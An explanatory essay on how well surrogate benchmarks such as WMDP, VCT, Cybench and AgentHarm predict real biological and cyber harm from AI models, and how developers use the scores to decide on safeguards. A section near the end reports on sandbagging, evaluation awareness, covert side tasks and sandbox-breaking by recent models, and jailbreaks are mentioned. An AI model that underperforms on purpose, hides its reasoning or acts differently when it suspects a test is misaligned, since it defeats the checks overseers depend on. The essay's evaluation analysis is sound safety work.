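# Whether surrogate safety benchmarks predict real-world harmful assistance from AI models

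## What surrogate benchmarks are and what they are asked to predict

A surrogate safety benchmark is a fixed set of scored tasks that are legal and reasonably safe to run. Nobody can ethically test whether an AI model would help someone build a biological or chemical weapon or attack a computer system, so these tasks stand in for that test. AI companies and government institutes run the benchmarks on new models and infer from the scores how dangerous each model might be. Many papers call the individual tasks "proxy tasks," which means the same as "surrogate tasks." The tasks only partly resemble the dangerous activity, and researchers disagree about how much the differences matter.

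A typical question in the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a surrogate benchmark, describes a failed virology experiment, often with an image, and the model has to work out what went wrong. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the test, aimed for questions that an internet search would not answer. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, cites an average score of 22.1% for expert virologists who had internet access and faced only questions from their own specialities. If a new model beats the virologists across the whole test, its developer learns that the model is good at diagnosing failed experiments from a description. But the developer has to decide whether a person with basic technical training could use the model to make a biological weapon, and the test involves no such person, laboratory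 or weapon. Anthropic faced this kind of decision in 2025 over Claude Opus 4. It had run ten biological evaluations but could not clearly rule out the danger, so it switched on stricter protections.

### Why evaluators use surrogates, and what forms they take

A direct test would mean recruiting people to try to build a weapon, which no ethics board would allow. Even without such a test, researchers who study AI assistance in weapons development or publish their results may inadvertently violate national security laws or the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Governments also classify much of the relevant data, particularly on how states use AI.

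Publishing benchmark questions can itself be dangerous, since a public file of the questions a weapon-maker most needs answered, with the right answers marked, would help weapon-makers. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by using questions one step away from the hazardous material. A question might concern a precursor (research that comes before the dangerous step), a neighbour (a less sensitive topic in the same field) or a component (such as one part of a cyberweapon). Experts then flagged anything that still looked sensitive, two more experts checked each biology and chemistry question, and outside lawyers reviewed the publication against US export controls. The team removed 122 biology questions. Part of the gap between this surrogate and its target is therefore deliberate, because experts looked for the questions closest to real harm and removed them.

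Surrogate tasks differ mainly in how much of the work they require. In a multiple-choice test, the model picks an option, so scoring is automatic and cheap. In an open-answer test, the model writes its answer, and a person or another AI model usually has to grade it. An agent task gives the model software tools and a goal and lets it act over many steps. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of agent tasks in biology, argues that evaluators need such tasks because models can now use tools to complete complex work from start to finish, which short questions do not test. In cybersecurity, evaluators also build small simulations of an organisation's computer network and see how far an agent gets through them.

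Human trials go furthest. An uplift study compares how well people do a task with an AI model and how well they do it with, for instance, only the internet; the gain is the uplift. The participants work on something harmless, such as growing low-risk bacteria or synthesising a pharmaceutical. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, express uplift as a ratio:

U = HAI / H

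Here HAI is the performance of people who have the model, and H is the performance of people who do not. If people without the model score 10 points and people with it score 25, U is 2.5. If people without it score zero, the ratio has no finite value, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a sign that the model has given someone an entirely new ability. They also want every study to test the model alone, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the participants contributed anything or simply passed along its answers.

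### Five benchmarks

A few tests recur across company reports and academic papers. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes xAI's safety framework, which lists VCT, WMDP and Cybench among the tests the company uses.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, by the count in *Controlling risks of AI in chemical science with agents* (2023). Li and colleagues built it to measure hazardous knowledge and to give researchers a yardstick for "unlearning", which means altering a trained model so that it loses such knowledge. (One version of their paper counts 4,157 questions.)

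FutureHouse, a research organisation, built the Language Agent Biology Benchmark (LAB-Bench) to test whether AI systems are useful assistants for biologists. Its multiple-choice questions cover ordinary research work, such as interpreting figures, manipulating sequences and designing protocols. AI companies have used parts of it in their biological risk evaluations.

SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to measure how well a model troubleshoots laboratory work with viruses, a skill with both legitimate and harmful uses. The test draws on dozens of expert virologists and targets tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists rarely write down.

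*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 professional-level puzzles from four "capture the flag" competitions, in which contestants exploit a flaw in a computer system to find a hidden string of text. It is meant to let developers and policymakers measure the hacking ability of AI agents. It rates each puzzle's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it, which ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

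*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 openly malicious tasks for agents with simulated tools, in 11 categories including fraud, cybercrime and harassment. It is designed to measure whether an agent refuses these tasks and whether, after a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safety training), it is still capable of completing them.

WMDP, LAB-Bench, VCT and Cybench are capability benchmarks, which measure what a model can do. AgentHarm is mainly a refusal benchmark, which uses a fixed set of requests to measure what a model declines to do. A low score is reassuring on a capability benchmark for a hazardous subject, while a high refusal rate is reassuring on a refusal benchmark. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference with two OpenAI models in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a review of 210 safety benchmarks.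 GPT-5 is more knowledgeable and coherent than the much older GPT-2, which could not have produced a weapon design, so one may judge GPT-5 less safe.

A capability score can reflect refusal as well as knowledge. In *Controlling risks of AI in chemical science with agents*, GPT-4 on its own answered 69% of the chemistry questions in WMDP correctly. Its accuracy fell to 43% when the researchers ran it inside a safety system called SciGuard, with an instruction to choose an option at random whenever a question might involve something hazardous. The researchers reasonably took the fall as a sign of resistance to misuse, but the underlying model was the same in both tests. An evaluator who saw only the 43% and took it for a measure of knowledge would have underestimated what GPT-4 knew.

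AgentHarm partly addresses this by pairing each malicious task with a harmless one on the same topic that needs similar steps. An agent that fails both tasks probably lacks the skill, while one that completes the harmless task but declines the malicious one is refusing.

### The chain from score to harm

Between a score and an injured person lies a series of conditions, all of which have to hold:

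1. The model has the skill.
2. The model gives the help to someone who means harm.
3. The user draws the help out and recognises the errors in it.
4. The user carries out the work.
5. The user gets hold of the materials and escapes detection.

For a single would-be attacker one can write the chance of harm as a product, in which each term is conditional on the ones before it:

P(harm) = P(skill) × P(help) × P(use) × P(work) × P(escape)

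A capability benchmark gives evidence about P(skill), and a refusal benchmark gives evidence about P(help). If P(skill) rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and nothing else changes, the chance of harm increases by a factor of 1.8. The capability benchmark doesn't indicate whether that chance started at one in ten or one in a million.

It is also doubtful that nothing else changes. A model that is better at troubleshooting may catch the user's mistakes as well as its own, and so raise P(use) and P(work) along with P(skill). Or it may do nothing of the kind, because the obstacle at the bench is a matter of practised hands. Much of the disagreement over surrogate benchmarks comes down to these later terms: how small they are for a novice, and how far a better model moves them. (The relevant comparison throughout is with the same attacker who has only the internet. An expert may already have most of what the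 model offers.)

Some developers and benchmark authors are careful to say which part of the chain their tests measure. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) presents its results on WMDP's chemistry questions as a measure of relevant knowledge, and adds that the test does not assess whether the model would give hazardous help in conversation or could apply its knowledge to a task with several steps. Li and colleagues similarly acknowledge that a model with a high score on WMDP as a whole may still lack the reasoning to combine what it knows into a workable sequence. AgentHarm touches on both skill and help, but its tools are simulated. Andriushchenko and colleagues acknowledge that this makes its tasks easier and less realistic than real ones.

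An uplift study covers more of the chain because real people have to get useful help from the model and, in a laboratory trial, carry out the work. However, the task is harmless, the organisers supply the materials, and participants don't have to avoid detection. In cybersecurity, an agent that runs commands on a computer does part of the work itself, so the user's own ability matters less. A benchmark such as Cybench can therefore measure actions, whereas a biology quiz measures only answers. It still leaves out conditions the agent would meet outside the puzzle, above all people defending the system.

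### Kinds of validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did, because they also wanted to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures what it is supposed to measure, and psychologists look for several kinds of evidence of it. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies this vocabulary to language models, and the table below applies it to surrogate benchmarks. The entry on predictive validity follows *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), and the one on external validity follows *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024).

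| Kind of validity | What has to be true | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Content | The tasks cover every important part of the thing measured | A chemical weapons test that covers synthesis but omits procurement falls short |
| Construct | The score reflects the quality that the test claims to measure | WMDP's biology score reflects hazardous knowledge, as opposed to general biology or a knack for multiple choice |
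| Convergent | Scores agree with scores on other tests of the same quality | Models that rank high on VCT also rank high on another test of virology troubleshooting |
| Discriminant | Scores agree less with tests of different qualities | A refusal benchmark ranks models differently from a reasoning benchmark |
| Predictive | Scores forecast a later outcome outside the test | Models with higher VCT scores give novices larger gains in a later laboratory trial |
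| External | Results carry over to other people, tasks and settings | A gain that students show with harmless bacteria also appears with other participants, in other laboratories |

Convergent and discriminant validity are the easiest to check, because they require only more benchmark scores. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how each benchmark ranked the models. Benchmarks of the same capability tended to agree, but they often agreed just as well with benchmarks of a different capability, so "knowledge" and "reasoning" were hard to distinguish. Agreement among refusal benchmarks was inconsistent, and many pairs had correlations near or below zero. In one part of the analysis, two benchmarks that shared a scoring format resembled each other more than two that shared a subject (regression coefficients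 of 0.275 and 0.138). One multiple-choice refusal test grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with free-response refusal tests.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to quote a single refusal score. Refusal may be several different things that depend on the task, the user and the setting, and if so, two sound tests could easily disagree. So this does not show that the benchmarks are badly made, and Desai and colleagues explicitly decline to draw that conclusion.

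Li and colleagues ran a convergent check with their 122 withheld questions. They tested two models on the public and withheld biology questions, before and after unlearning, and found similar accuracy on both sets each time. This is decent evidence that removing the most sensitive questions did not change what the test measures, at least for those two models. But both sets test knowledge, so their agreement is not evidence about the rest of the chain.

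A company most needs predictive validity, but this is the hardest kind to establish because it requires an outcome measured outside the test. Nobody can collect the obvious outcome, which is real-world harm. The nearest substitute is another surrogate, such as a laboratory trial on harmless organisms, which needs its own argument for external validity. Vaccaro and colleagues consider the need for this further argument unavoidable, and note that performance on proxy tasks does not always predict how people and AI systems perform on real decisions.

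All six terms apply to the inferences drawn from a test's scores, though they are easy to misread as properties of the test itself. Predictive validity, for example, belongs to a particular inference from a WMDP score, not to WMDP. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) takes this position, following the psychologist Samuel Messick. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, likewise finds that the literature increasingly warns that high scores are "not self-interpreting".

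The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives the model CWM 78.1% on WMDP's biology questions, against 83.2% to 86.4% for three other openly available models, and 64.6% on the chemistry questions, against 65.9% to 76.5%. These scores are good evidence that CWM knows no more of this material than models anyone can already download, since that inference only requires WMDP to rank models by knowledge roughly correctly. They offer very little support for the inference that CWM would bring a novice no closer to a weapon than a search engine would, because that depends on every step between answering test questions and helping a novice build a weapon.

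Li and colleagues hold that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge needed for malicious use, but that a model with a high score is not necessarily unsafe. The first claim is plausible if the model was trying to answer correctly, and SciGuard's 43% is a reason to check that it was.

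## The case for using the scores, as a graded signal or as a screen

Li and colleagues hold that a low score is more informative than a high one. If so, a benchmark is useful mainly as a screen. Evaluators can use it to clear a model, but a model that isn't cleared may still be harmless. Others treat scores as a graded signal, so that each rise is a reason to be somewhat more worried, even if nobody can say how much more. SecureBio holds both views, but they lead to different conclusions once a model is past the cutoff. If a model's VCT score rises from 30% to 60%, someone who reads the score as a graded signal becomes more concerned, but someone who uses VCT as a screen, with the cutoff at the virologists' 22.1%, learns nothing from the rise.

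### Scores as a graded signal

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* defends using the scores as a graded signal. It ranks evidence about AI and biological weapons in four tiers. The lowest is theoretical argument, such as reasoning from the failures of past bioweapon programmes or from AI's usefulness in other fields. SecureBio credits these arguments with bringing people and money into the field, but doubts that they can persuade a sceptic or support a costly decision. The second tier is evaluations, from multiple-choice exams to agent tasks. The third is uplift studies in real laboratories, and the highest is actual incidents and near misses.

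Even an incident might be hard to interpret, because investigators would have to show that the attacker could not have succeeded without AI. SecureBio expects the first offenders to be people who could almost have succeeded without it, and notes that the investigations of the US anthrax letters and the Aum Shinrikyo cult took years. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. That wording doesn't make clear what the scientists intended or how much Claude had helped them, and both would matter in deciding whether the case was a near miss.

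Much of the case for evaluations is about cost. SecureBio estimates that developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and running it on a new model costs a fraction of that. An uplift study with enough participants to give a reliable answer costs millions. SecureBio thinks researchers might repeat such a study once a year, but not for every release. A yearly study would have covered one of Anthropic's four releases between June and November 2026. Anthropic published a *System Card* (2026), which reports a new model's test results, for each of Claude Mythos 5 (9 June), Claude Opus 5 (24 July) and Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September). It released the next version on 9 November, with *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

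A trial that finds no uplift goes out of date much sooner than one that finds it. A reader who commented on SecureBio's essay pointed out that if one model gives people uplift, a more capable successor presumably does too. But after a trial finds no uplift, the next model may still provide it, so that is when a cheap, repeatable test is most needed.

SecureBio compares evaluations to the laboratory studies that drug developers run before clinical trials, which are also cheaper and less realistic than the trials themselves. The comparison is reasonable on cost but weaker on validity, because drug developers can check their laboratory results against many completed trials. SecureBio concedes that "the linkage between eval performance and harm potential is poorly understood", and hopes that future trials will reveal "correlates of uplift", meaning benchmark results that track people's gains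 in the laboratory.

Until then, using the scores as a graded signal requires assuming only that models with higher scores tend to be more dangerous. Equal increases in score need not mean equal increases in risk, and SecureBio doubts that they do. Coding agents became useful quite suddenly once they were good enough for many real jobs, and SecureBio thinks it may be impossible to predict where a similar jump would come in biology.

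Small differences in score deserve little weight. In 2026 Anthropic updated its version of VCT to support the thinking and effort settings of newer models. Claude Opus 5 went from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5 went from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their ranking. Anthropic does not consider these changes meaningful. That seems right, so a gap of three or four points between two models on this test is not a reason to call one more dangerous. SecureBio's answer to noise is to run many good tests and look at the results together.

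### Scores as a screen

In June 2025, Ho and Berg argued for using the scores as a screen. They hold that a model that does poorly on biological risk benchmarks probably adds very little risk, while strong performance is "highly ambiguous". A model can't supply knowledge it lacks, but having the knowledge may not lead to harm, because any later step between score and harm may fail.

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how lopsided this can be. Call a model "dangerous" if it would give a novice a large uplift towards a weapon, and "harmless" otherwise. After a high score, the probability that the model is dangerous is

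P(dangerous | high) = P(dangerous) × P(high | dangerous) / P(high)

where P(high) counts high scores from both kinds of model. All the numbers that follow are illustrative. Suppose that an evaluator starts with a 10% probability that a new model is dangerous, that 95% of dangerous models score high, and that 60% of harmless models do so as well, because a model can know a lot of virology and still be of little use to a novice at the bench. Then

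P(dangerous | high) = (0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.60) = 0.095 / 0.635 ≈ 15%

P(dangerous | low) = (0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.40) = 0.005 / 0.365 ≈ 1.4%

The same calculation is easier to follow with 1,000 models. Of the 100 that are dangerous, 95 score high, as do 540 of the 900 that are harmless. That makes 635 high scorers, of which 95 are dangerous, and 365 low scorers, of which 5 are dangerous. A high score raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 10% to 15%, which hardly justifies running the test, while a low score reduces it by a factor of seven, to about 1.4%.

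Nobody has measured the 95% or the 60%, and doing so would require already knowing which models are dangerous. The example still shows why a low score is reassuring, since dangerous models rarely get one, and why a high score is ambiguous when harmless models get one so often.

The example also shows how the graded view could be right about a set of tests even if the screening view is right about each of them. One high score multiplies the odds of danger by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. Five high scores on independent tests would multiply them by about 10, raising the probability from 10% to roughly 53%. This is the best argument for SecureBio's advice to use many tests, but it requires the tests to be independent. If all five draw on the same general knowledge of biology, a harmless but knowledgeable model will pass them all, and the fifth high score adds almost nothing to the first. Desai and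 colleagues had difficulty telling one capability from another by benchmark scores, which suggests that this is a concern.

A screen also stops being useful when every model of interest scores high. Ho and Berg found that two of the three most common biology benchmarks were largely saturated by mid-2025, with VCT the exception. Anthropic calls a VCT score notable if it reaches the virologists' average, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, more than two and a half times that average. At this cutoff, VCT can still clear a small or weak model, but it can no longer clear Anthropic's leading models, which score well above it.

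### When a low score stops reassuring

A low score is reassuring in the example only because 95% of dangerous models are assumed to score high. That share depends on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and training that evaluators use to bring out a model's best performance. If poor elicitation lowers the share to 60%, the same as for harmless models, a low score leaves the probability that a model is dangerous at its starting value of 10%. The table shows this case and a few others, all with illustrative numbers and the same starting probability.

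| Dangerous models that score high | Harmless models that score high | Probability of danger after a high score | Probability of danger after a low score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 60% | 15% | 1.4% |
| 80% | 60% | 13% | 5.3% |
| 60% | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| 60% | 40% | 14% | 6.9% |
| 40% | 60% | 6.9% | 14% |

A moderate drop in the share of dangerous models that score high, from 95% to 80%, almost quadruples the probability that a low-scoring model is dangerous. The effect also depends on which models' scores fall. In the fourth row, poor elicitation lowers the scores of both dangerous and harmless models, and the screen keeps some of its value. In the last row, dangerous models underperform so much more than harmless ones that a low score slightly raises the probability that a model is dangerous.

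SecureBio says benchmark scores are typically a lower bound on what a model can do, because web search, extra training on specialised data or better prompts can all raise performance substantially. A motivated user with time to experiment may well get more out of a model than a standard test does. Outsiders often can't judge how much more. Ho and Berg found in 2025 that system cards often left out how the developer had elicited the model's capabilities and whether that effort was sufficient, although such details seem unlikely to help an attacker.

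Refusals are a common form of under-elicitation, as the SciGuard result showed. Anthropic found in 2026 that its expert exercises, uplift trials and automated tests for known weapons were all prone to it. It therefore took several of its scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1, with the safeguards removed. Even this version refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the sensitive biology tasks. Anthropic believes this does not significantly change its conclusions. That is clearly right for the tests on which the model scored above the cutoff, since better elicitation could only have raised the score. The problem is more serious where Anthropic concludes that a model falls short of the cutoff.

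Sandbagging, a model's deliberate underperformance on a test, is worse for a screen than clumsy prompting, because it need not affect all models equally. A model can only hide a skill that it has. Anthropic says that its monitoring found no instances of sandbagging by Mythos 5.1. But it also found that the model was among the most capable it had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing covert side tasks without detection, and it took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. The search for sandbagging is itself a kind of screen, and a clean result reassures only as far as the monitoring would have caught the behaviour. (A developer could produce the same pattern of scores on purpose. SecureBio warns that once test results trigger regulation, a company might suppress a model's performance on the dangerous tests while its underlying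 abilities continue to grow.)

A model that sandbags selectively has to suspect that it is being tested, and there are some measurements of how often recent models do. In Anthropic's automated audits, which put a model in many situations, an AI investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each transcript, and a judge model rates it from 1 to 10. A rating of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives the share of transcripts rated 6 or more as 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and its public version, Fable 5.2, also voiced suspicion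 of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic thinks this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

The 43% does not belong in the table. The audits look at conduct, not skill in biology, and a model may be more or less suspicious of a virology question than of a staged ethical dilemma. More importantly, the figure does not show whether suspicion raises or lowers scores. A model that notices a test might refuse more, try harder or behave better, and only some of these would lower its score on a capability benchmark. On this point, cheema criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. Still, the rate is highest in the newest and most capable of the four models. If awareness does lower scores on dangerous tasks, it probably lowers them most in the models most likely to be dangerous, which is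 the worst pattern for a screen. Anthropic seems to take the general worry seriously. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that test awareness is more common than the company believes among the limitations of its argument about misaligned models.

### Decisions that rest on "cannot rule out"

Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 followed the logic of a screen. When it announced the decision, Anthropic explained that its policy at the time required stronger protections if a model reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below one. Under the second condition, uncertainty was enough to require the protections. The threshold in question was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The protections,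 known as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), included classifiers that block a narrow class of harmful answers and tighter security around the model's weights.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was well below the threshold, although it had improved somewhat on proxy tasks related to biological weapons. Opus 4 did clearly better on some proxy tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried before, but Anthropic did not conclude that it had crossed the threshold. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that "we at least feel it's close enough that we can't rule it out." The tests also separated Opus 4 from Claude Sonnet 4, which improved more modestly on its predecessor and, in Anthropic's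 judgment, did not approach the level of concern.

Scores had less influence on this decision than it might appear. Anthropic also states that, after launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it decided to put the enhanced protections on its next most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary, because it wanted to have them ready early and practise using them. A later account from Anthropic attributes the decision to improving performance on its evaluations, which is true but incomplete. The trend in scores up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the expectation that it would continue, had already largely settled the decision. This use of scores is closer to a graded signal than to a cutoff.

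By 2026 Anthropic was using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1, roughly the earlier threshold, covers helping people with basic training make known weapons. CB-2 covers new weapons. A model crosses it if it can replace the scarce, world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit.

"Cannot rule out" has become the normal position on CB-1. In the Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic reports end-to-end scores of 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, both above the cutoff of 0.80, in addition to the high VCT score. It plans to drop a third automated test, on DNA design, because it doubts that the results meaningfully indicate whether the designs would work biologically. The strength of the conclusion varies within the document. Anthropic says the test results support the view that the model's capabilities "may cross" CB-1. In the section on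 thresholds, it says that being fully confident whether any model passes is difficult, and that it has "conservatively treated" earlier models as having passed. In the executive summary, it judges outright that the model has CB-1 capabilities. A reader who saw only the summary would mistake a precaution for a finding that the model had passed. Anthropic took the same precaution with Claude Sonnet 5.5, which it deployed with the protections it had used for Opus 5.

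Anthropic still makes the reassuring inference for CB-2, and it relies heavily on human judgement to do so. In the Mythos 5.1 exercises, experts rated the model's help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Two chemistry experts considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. The biologists' median rating was 2. No expert has yet given any model a 4. Anthropic concluded that the model falls short of CB-2 because its original ideas were weak, its strategic judgement and calibration were poor, and it made mistakes that only an expert would catch.

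Two details make this reassuring conclusion less secure. First, the experts generally worked with the helpful-only version of the model, and Anthropic acknowledges that the calibration problems may be more pronounced in that version than in the finished model. Some of the weakness that supports the conclusion may therefore come from how the model was prepared for testing. Second, in a separate exercise on protecting crops from a hypothetical engineered disease, biologists worked alongside specialists in using language models. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of three generalist teams from those of two teams with plant disease specialists, and seven of the nine participants who gave a rating thought the task impossible without the model. Anthropic agrees that the generalists largely overcame the gap in expertise in this scenario. Five teams are too few to settle anything, but the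 result is directly relevant to CB-2, which concerns whether a model can substitute for specialists.

Anthropic's biology results for the next model, Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, followed the same pattern. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, yet no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic again decided that the model had not crossed CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision, but he asks what number would have changed it, and he is not convinced that this method would give advance notice of a sudden jump. His complaint is fair, because a screen needs a cutoff that the developer fixes beforehand, and a graded signal needs at least a rule for when the accumulated rise is too much. Anthropic's policy may be moving away from cutoffs altogether.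 According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of part of an earlier system card, the version adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk.

### Unequal costs of error

The main argument for acting on such uncertain evidence is that the two possible mistakes are not equally bad. If a developer protects a harmless model, it spends money and annoys some users. If it clears a dangerous one, many people may die. SecureBio calls this a "catastrophic asymmetry", and it can be written as a simple rule. Let C be the cost of the protections, L the expected loss from releasing a dangerous model without them, and p the probability that the model is dangerous. If the protections would prevent the loss, they are worth having when

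p × L > C, or equivalently p > C / L

Suppose, again for illustration, that the loss is 20 times the cost. The developer should then protect any model with more than a 5% probability of being dangerous. In the original example, a model with a high score has a 15% probability and gets the protections, while one with a low score has a 1.4% probability and does not. An untested model, at 10%, would also get them, so the test changes the developer's decision only for models with low scores. If elicitation is poor, the test loses its practical value, because the developer will release a model without protections, believing the probability is 1.4% when it is really 10%.

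If the loss is 100 times the cost, the threshold for adding protections falls to 1%. Every model then gets protections whatever its score, so the developer doesn't need to pay for the test. The argument from unequal costs therefore supports using a benchmark only when the ratio of loss to cost is within a certain range.

False alarms also do harm. Help Net Security reports that the public Fable models block most biology research tasks, and that organisations needing this help have to apply for access to Mythos. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 40% fewer biology blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and it says the safeguards are equally robust. If so, caution now obstructs less research, which strengthens the case for it even if the tests are no better. A false alarm affects the developer and its customers, while a missed danger affects everyone. Ho and Berg note that developers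 have an incentive to test or report too little to avoid the extra friction, and suggest that outside evaluations may deserve more trust.

Ho and Berg consider Anthropic largely justified in activating ASL-3, but they don't think the existing tests are strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to build biological weapons. These positions are consistent because a 10% or 15% chance that a model is dangerous is enough to justify protections against a catastrophe, even though the model is probably harmless. But the decision to protect Opus 4 then can't count as a success for the benchmarks, since a cautious developer with no benchmark might have done the same. The developer is also unlikely to find out later whether the alarm was false. If no attack follows, the protections may have worked, or the model may never have been dangerous.

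## The case that surrogate tasks leave out what stops an attacker

Sceptics expect false alarms because they doubt that a lack of information stops most would-be attackers. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, argue that anyone who says a model raises the risk needs a precise threat model (a stated account of who would do harm, by what steps and with what resources) and a sound way of testing it. They reviewed the published research and found both inadequate. Most studies of language models tested whether a model makes information easier to get. But getting information is an early step, and the attacker must still produce a biological agent and release it. Peppin and colleagues knew of no study that connected better information to success at those later steps.

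Early studies mostly found no significant benefit from language models, even in providing information. The RAND Corporation had 45 participants plan a biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using a language model. The plans made with a model did not score significantly higher. OpenAI ran a similar comparison with 100 participants and found no statistically significant gain either. Peppin and colleagues concluded that current models posed no immediate risk, but wrote that dismissing the danger altogether "would be irresponsible".

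Those results are now out of date. *How to solve AI biosecurity* points out that by April 2025 OpenAI considered its models close to "high risk", and that people in an Anthropic trial did 2.53 times as well with Claude Opus 4. The trial is good evidence against the claim that models add nothing to a web search. But it was text-based, as Ho and Berg note, so it doesn't affect the argument about the later steps.

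### Hands-on skill

Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* describes the muscle memory and sense memory that delicate laboratory procedures require, which people learn from mentors rather than from text. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, the biodefence scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that some tacit knowledge is spread across a team or an organisation, so no single member has all of it. Her main example is the Soviet anthrax weapon. Staff at a plant in Stepnogorsk, Kazakhstan, received samples and extensive protocols from the institute that had designed the weapon, but took five years to produce it. They filled the gaps in their knowledge only when scientists from the institute came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the new site required three additional years of testing.

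A text benchmark can test the part of this knowledge that experts can put into words, as VCT does when it asks why an experiment failed. Such a benchmark can't test whether a person could carry out the remedy or would recognise a wrong answer. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that novices can't check a model's advice, and that even error-free advice doesn't give them the skill to follow it.

Ho and Berg reply that manual skill is only one kind of tacit knowledge, and that expert virologists don't seem to regard it as much more important than the other obstacles. They infer that anyone who thought tacit knowledge in general was the barrier should be more worried now that models outscore virologists on VCT. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* argues from the same benchmark that publicly available models risk turning amateurs into capable attackers. Ho and Berg's weaker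 inference is safer because it requires only that one obstacle among several has shrunk.

*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues against the idea of a tacit knowledge barrier and warns that safety assessments which rely on it create a false sense of security. It discusses a Norwegian ultranationalist who, without training, completed complex chemical syntheses and built an explosive. His case is good evidence that amateurs can sometimes learn difficult practical work alone. It is much weaker evidence of how often they succeed, because people who tried and gave up are harder to count, and he did not have to keep an organism alive. The Soviet case may overstate the difficulty, because the plant was part of a state weapons programme and a small group might be satisfied with far less.

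### Equipment, materials and organisation

Ho and Berg cite virologists who say that making synthetic viruses takes well-equipped laboratories, which are expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and materials. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that the work is hard to organise, because each stage needs different expertise and secrecy makes it harder for a programme's members to learn from one another. Export controls can also force a programme to combine equipment from suppliers whose products don't fit together.

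A benchmark can include tasks such as planning a project, listing its requirements or spotting a gap in its staffing. No written test can show whether a supplier would refuse the order or a colleague would notice something odd. Ho and Berg think Anthropic's planning trial may have covered some of this, but Anthropic published too little detail for them to be sure.

The usual reply is that many people already have access to a laboratory. Thirty thousand people are a tiny share of humanity but a large number of potential attackers. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* adds that the cost and expertise needed for biological weapons have been falling for nearly a century. However, Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk* reports that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences every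 year, and attacks remain extremely rare. Most people with the skill evidently do not want to use it this way. Safety therefore depends partly on would-be attackers continuing to lack the skill, and a capable model could help them gain it.

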